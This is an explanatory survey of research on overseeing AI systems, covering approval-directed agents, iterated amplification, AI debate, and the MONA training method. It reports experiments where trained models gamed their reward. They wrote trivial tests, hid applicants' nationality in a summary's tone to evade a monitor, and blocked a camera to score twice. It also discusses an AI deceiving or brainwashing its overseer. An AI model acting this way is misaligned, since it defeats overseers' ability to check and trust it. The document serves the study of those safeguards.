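Arthur estimates the rating that Hugh would give each possible action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In the simplest version, Arthur can put a probability on any sentence in ordinary English. For each action, it predicts the rating from 0 to 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide.

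Christiano's example is a bridge with a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. Suppose the alternative is a ten-minute detour. Arthur doesn't know whether the bridge is sound but believes Hugh would know. If Hugh rates the better action 1 and the other 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Arthur has predicted Hugh correctly but still taken a foolish risk, because Hugh's ratings don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a delay.

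Suppose Hugh instead gives 1 for crossing a sound bridge, 0 for crossing one that collapses, and 0.999 for the detour either way. Crossing still has an expected score of 0.99, but the detour now scores 0.999, so Arthur takes it. Hugh could also mark down any crossing by a driver who hadn't checked the bridge. In both cases he has to rate actions with Arthur's ignorance in mind, and he wouldn't learn to do that by thinking longer about the bridge itself.

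An agent that pursues a goal instead chooses actions by their outcomes. If a shopkeeper tells it to get the best possible customer ratings, it may find that fake reviews work best. Arthur would reject fake reviews if it predicted that Hugh would disapprove of them, even if Hugh would enjoy the ratings. Christiano also expected this design to fail less badly. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur does mediocre work, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal may have reason to hide the error from him. The drawback is that an action must look good to both Arthur and Hugh. At chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the winning moves.

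Unlike an agent that asks permission for each action, Arthur can make thousands of decisions in the time Hugh takes to read one prompt. Because the rating is hypothetical, the imagined Hugh can also have assistants, powerful computers and the benefit of hindsight. Arthur can still ask the real Hugh, and when Arthur is unsure, asking may be the action the imagined Hugh would rate highest. The real Hugh can also correct Arthur, which a patient in a coma can't do with software that predicts her wishes.

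A reader of *Recent AI safety work* asked how Arthur, the AI, would differ from a simulated copy of Hugh, its overseer. The reply was that Arthur doesn't need to simulate Hugh to predict what he would approve. A wife can predict that her husband will hate a holiday without reproducing his thoughts.

### Building up the overseer's judgement

Arthur, the AI, has to predict how Hugh, its overseer, would rate most actions, because Hugh won't actually rate them. Christiano suggested that Hugh occasionally think hard about a real action and record his rating, to give Arthur examples to learn from. But these examples would cover only actions that Hugh can judge, and a very capable system might propose some that he couldn't judge even after a year of thought.

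Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed a way past this limit called iterated amplification. A person, H, answers hard questions with help from copies of an AI model, X, which then learns from the results. Four processes run side by side:

1. H receives a question, asks X a series of smaller questions, reads the answers and then gives an answer of her own.
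2. A second model learns to imitate how H picks the smaller questions and combines the answers, so that she needn't do it every time.
3. The imitator, with X's help, answers many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only the questions she could have answered alone. Once X has learned to answer those, H can split slightly harder questions into parts that X can answer, and X then learns to answer the harder questions too. If all goes well, X ends up approximating a huge team of copies of H.

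Suppose each member of the team can ask five smaller questions and the chain goes three levels down. Then up to

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156

copies contribute an answer. At ten minutes each, that comes to 26 hours of thought, which gives "considered at length" a definite meaning even though nobody ever sits and thinks for 26 hours. Mistakes can add up, however. If each answer has a 99 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all 156 are right is

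0.99¹⁵⁶ ≈ 21 per cent,

so the team also needs ways to catch errors.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. The model learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, compared with tens of millions of correct answers for ordinary training. But a hand-written program took the place of the human overseer, so the tests don't show whether people can divide a question such as where to build a railway into parts that others can answer separately.

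### Debate as an aid to the judge

In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and a human judge decides between them. Proponents hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth, so that the judge can settle questions she couldn't answer alone.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had judges choose between two answers to questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. The AI debaters could read and quote the stories, and software marked which quotations were genuine. For comparison, some judges questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time.

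| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive made AI judges more accurate, but making the single adviser more persuasive made them less accurate. This is a reason to worry about any intermediary who is the only one the principal hears from.

These debates were fairly easy to judge, because a genuine quotation can settle a question about a story. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used harder material in experiments with 507 people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The debates concerned little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6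 per cent, while accuracy with a single adviser was roughly unchanged, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent.

Debate improved people's judgements, but their accuracy of 57.6 per cent was not far above guessing between two answers. The two groups finished only nine points apart because the debate group had started lower. Groups of judges did better with weighted voting, rising from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Carro and colleagues also report that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, but that rise could easily be due to chance. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent but appeared to lower Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79.

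The reason may be partly how a judge treats the arguments. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one AI proposed solutions to programming and logic problems, another criticised them, and a weaker model judged whether they were correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairings of debater and judge, where the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them, much as the pension trustees recorded that a member had received advice. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but before relying on a debate, a developer could check whether the critic has this advantage and whether the judge tests its objections. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's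 first statement, so longer exchanges may add little.

### Training against a judge who makes mistakes

An AI that learns from a judge's approval may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind using mathematics problems with known answers. A weaker model judged the solutions without seeing the answers. When the stronger model trained alone, it reached 72.6 per cent accuracy and then got worse, although the judge's approval kept rising. When it also trained as a critic of its own solutions, it reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 per cent, so debate closed

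(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 45 per cent

of the gap. The lasting accuracy matters more than the extra two points, because in real use nobody would have the answers and know when to stop training. But the researchers had to limit the critic to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, it wrote longer and longer attacks and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length over accuracy.

In theory, a judge may need to read very little of a debate. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a debater that writes out every step of a calculation and an opponent that points to one step as wrong. The judge checks only that step. If the calculation has s elementary logical steps, she needs to read at most

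log₂ s + 3

bits, or about 23 for a million steps. That would be a great saving of a principal's time, but it requires each step to be plainly right or wrong. Whether Hugh should move his mother into a care home doesn't break down that way.

The opponent must also be able to find the mistake, but a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many difficult pieces that nobody can. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) offers a partial solution in which one AI divides a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. An honest estimator can then win on average with about as much computation as its dishonest opponent uses. However, the method can't distinguish false claims from true ones whose only available arguments are unstable, meaning that tiny changes in the estimates would reverse the conclusion.

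### Approval before anyone sees the result

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, take a different approach, which they compare to Christiano's approval-directed agents. Their method's full name is myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. "Myopic" means short-sighted, and it describes how the agent learns. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the step with the highest

reward now + expected rewards from later steps.

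MONA favours the step with the highest

reward now + the overseer's approval of this step.

The overseer approves a step if she expects it to be useful later. The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but only ones that make sense to her before anyone sees the result. It gains nothing from a step whose only purpose is to set up a later trick.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and earned rewards when the program passed those tests. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Under MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better programs, as measured by independent tests.

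In the second setting, a model summarised loan applications and then decided each one from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary, by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh applicant. Under MONA, changing an applicant's nationality made little difference.

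The third was a simple game in which an agent earned a reward for each box it pushed into a hole, and the game ended when a camera detected a box going in. An agent trained to plan far ahead learned to block the camera and push in two boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one, as intended.

MONA also stops an agent from learning good plans that its overseer can't follow. Farquhar and colleagues think it would struggle to produce a move like the Go program AlphaGo's 37th in a 2016 match, which baffled experts and turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend the method for today's systems. It also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear.

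The protection depends on how the overseer forms her approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways, roughly from safest to least safe:

| What the overseer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help her finish the task herself | Rules out plans she couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Rules out plans she can't follow |
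| Asks a better predictor, such as a research team | The predictor may foresee a trick and not mention it |
| Finishes the task herself in a simulation and looks at the result | The agent may nudge her into completing a trick |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulation | Stops only tricks that the simulation can't reproduce |
| Lets the agent finish in reality | Works like ordinary training |

The last three all judge a step by its results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried this by basing approval on the decision that an unchanging model reached from each summary. The agent learned to steer that model through the summary's tone, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

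Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested approval from a simple model trained on examples of the box game. The best version of the agent never blocked the camera to score twice, but it completed the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent under perfect approval. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiments, and an agent that rarely completes the task has few chances to cheat. The result is therefore weak evidence that learned approval is safe, but it suggests that making such approval useful may be hard.

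### How much thought, and by which Hugh

Whoever builds the AI, Arthur, has to specify what it means for its overseer, Hugh, to consider an action "at length". Hugh may rate an action differently after an afternoon at his desk than after a year with a hundred assistants. Christiano prefers an amount of thought close to the afternoon. He argues that Hugh needs to know only what Arthur knows to rate an action well enough. If one of two boxes contains a diamond, Hugh needs to work out which box is more likely to hold it given Arthur's evidence, not where it actually is. Rating a whole possible future for humanity would take far more thought.

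This reply works well when Hugh already knows what he wants, as most people do with diamonds. It helps less if Arthur is deciding whether to sell the family business, because Hugh may have all the facts and still not know how much the business means to him. And as Arthur comes to know more than Hugh, even judging the evidence will take Hugh longer than an afternoon.

Christiano worried that very long reflection could change Hugh, who might come to care less about the real world or decide that he was living in a simulation. Arthur would then serve a version of Hugh that the present Hugh would not trust. Christiano's remedy is to improve the overseer gradually, with each version approving the next. That makes sudden changes less likely, but a series of small changes, each acceptable to the Hugh who approves it, could still lead to a result the first Hugh would have rejected. One forum commenter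 feared that a manipulator, who would need to succeed only once, might persuade Hugh to hand over the overseer's job.

Hugh may also approve of things he doesn't understand. Another commenter pointed out that if Arthur searches through enough actions, it may find one whose description alone would brainwash the imagined Hugh into approving it. Someone in the same discussion replied that the overseer should be smarter than whatever process suggests the actions, which is what iterated amplification tries to achieve. Christiano also proposed that Arthur's internal steps should follow Hugh's approval, so that Arthur wouldn't run such a search. But Hugh would then have to judge steps even more obscure than the action.

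The overseer could refuse everything he can't follow. Christiano illustrates the drawback with an AI that defends its design for a particle accelerator using physics that nobody understands. If people always reject such designs, they permanently lose whatever benefits the designs could have brought. Approving them and waiting to see what happens means judging by results, which is the method that let nationality back into the loan decisions.

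### Steven Byrnes and the imagined Hugh

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts that iterated amplification could ever produce very powerful AI, but he wants to keep the idea of approval-directed agents. In *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026), he builds on an argument by Abram Demski. An agent that tries to maximise future ratings from Hugh, its overseer, has a reason to deceive or brainwash him. Having the agent put each plan to Hugh as he is today removes that reason, because he would hate a plan to brainwash him.

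Byrnes accepts two difficulties that Demski raised. First, no real person could rate the plans fast enough, since even a human considers several plans a second. A learned imitation of Hugh would have to rate them instead, and it might differ from him. Second, the imitation could not judge a plan that relied on science the real Hugh had never heard of.

He thinks human pride shows that something like this can still work in a mind. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex wants Hugh's praise but doesn't want to win it with a lie, because he imagines Hugh disapproving of the lie while Alex is still planning it. One commenter replied that nothing would correct the imagined Hugh if his approval drifted away from what is good. Another suspected that Alex is honest because the real Hugh might find him out.

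Byrnes argues that some people live up to their self-image even when they are sure nobody will know. If even a few people sometimes do this, a brain can work that way, and he hopes to learn how. This fairly answers the suspicion about Alex's motives, but drift remains a serious problem. Alex can find out that he misjudged Hugh by talking to him, so an AI with an imagined overseer would probably need regular contact with the real one. Byrnes says he has no plan yet for building such an AI.

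### AI that protects the time to think

Each of these designs works only if an AI can estimate Hugh's considered judgement. If he needs a year to answer a question, his answer may depend on whom he talks to during that year, and predicting his answer doesn't establish which conversations he ought to have.

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition* (2021), Christiano gives AI a different role. He uses "deliberation" broadly, for working out what we want, learning about the world and settling disagreements. Competition, which includes making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars, puts pressure on deliberation because people who stop to think may fall behind. Rivals could agree to pause, but they would have to give up economic growth as well as fighting, and each would worry about the other cheating.

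Christiano's alternative is to let AIs continue the competition on people's behalf. Alice and Bob each have an AI that earns money for them and keeps them safe while they take as long as they like to decide what they want. Each then tells their AI how to use what it has gained. A cooling-off period does something similar on a small scale for a house buyer, because the contract reserves the house for her while she thinks.

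The AIs would still make many decisions in the meantime, such as whether to sell a factory. They could base these on an estimate of what Alice or Bob would approve after a few hours' thought, and leave the larger questions open. Hypothetical approval would then give Alice and Bob time to deliberate instead of replacing their deliberation. But some business decisions can't be undone, so an AI that only gives Alice time could still eliminate options she would have wanted.

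Christiano also warns that Alice and Bob, who need to talk to each other to deliberate well, can use those conversations to manipulate each other. If they separate, they are safer but can't learn from each other. Their bargaining positions will also shift while they talk. At the start, neither knows who will end up richer, so both have a reason to agree on fair terms. That reason disappears once one AI has clearly won. They could agree early not to look at the results until they have settled their differences. Christiano finds such arrangements odd and doesn't claim to have a full solution.

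He also worries about losing the discipline that competition imposes. A community that reasons badly normally loses influence to others that reason better, but if AIs protect its wealth, it can go on making the same mistakes with enormous resources. In the comments on the essay, Christiano contrasted a hopeful view, in which only a few go wrong and competition removes them, with a pessimistic one, in which almost everyone would go wrong without competition. He saw little evidence that people often regress permanently. No society has been free of competition for long, so history can't show which view is right.

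Christiano doesn't rule out people eventually letting an AI work out what they would want and no longer consulting anyone alive. He expects this to become possible many years before everyone is ready for it, and he would wait until they are.
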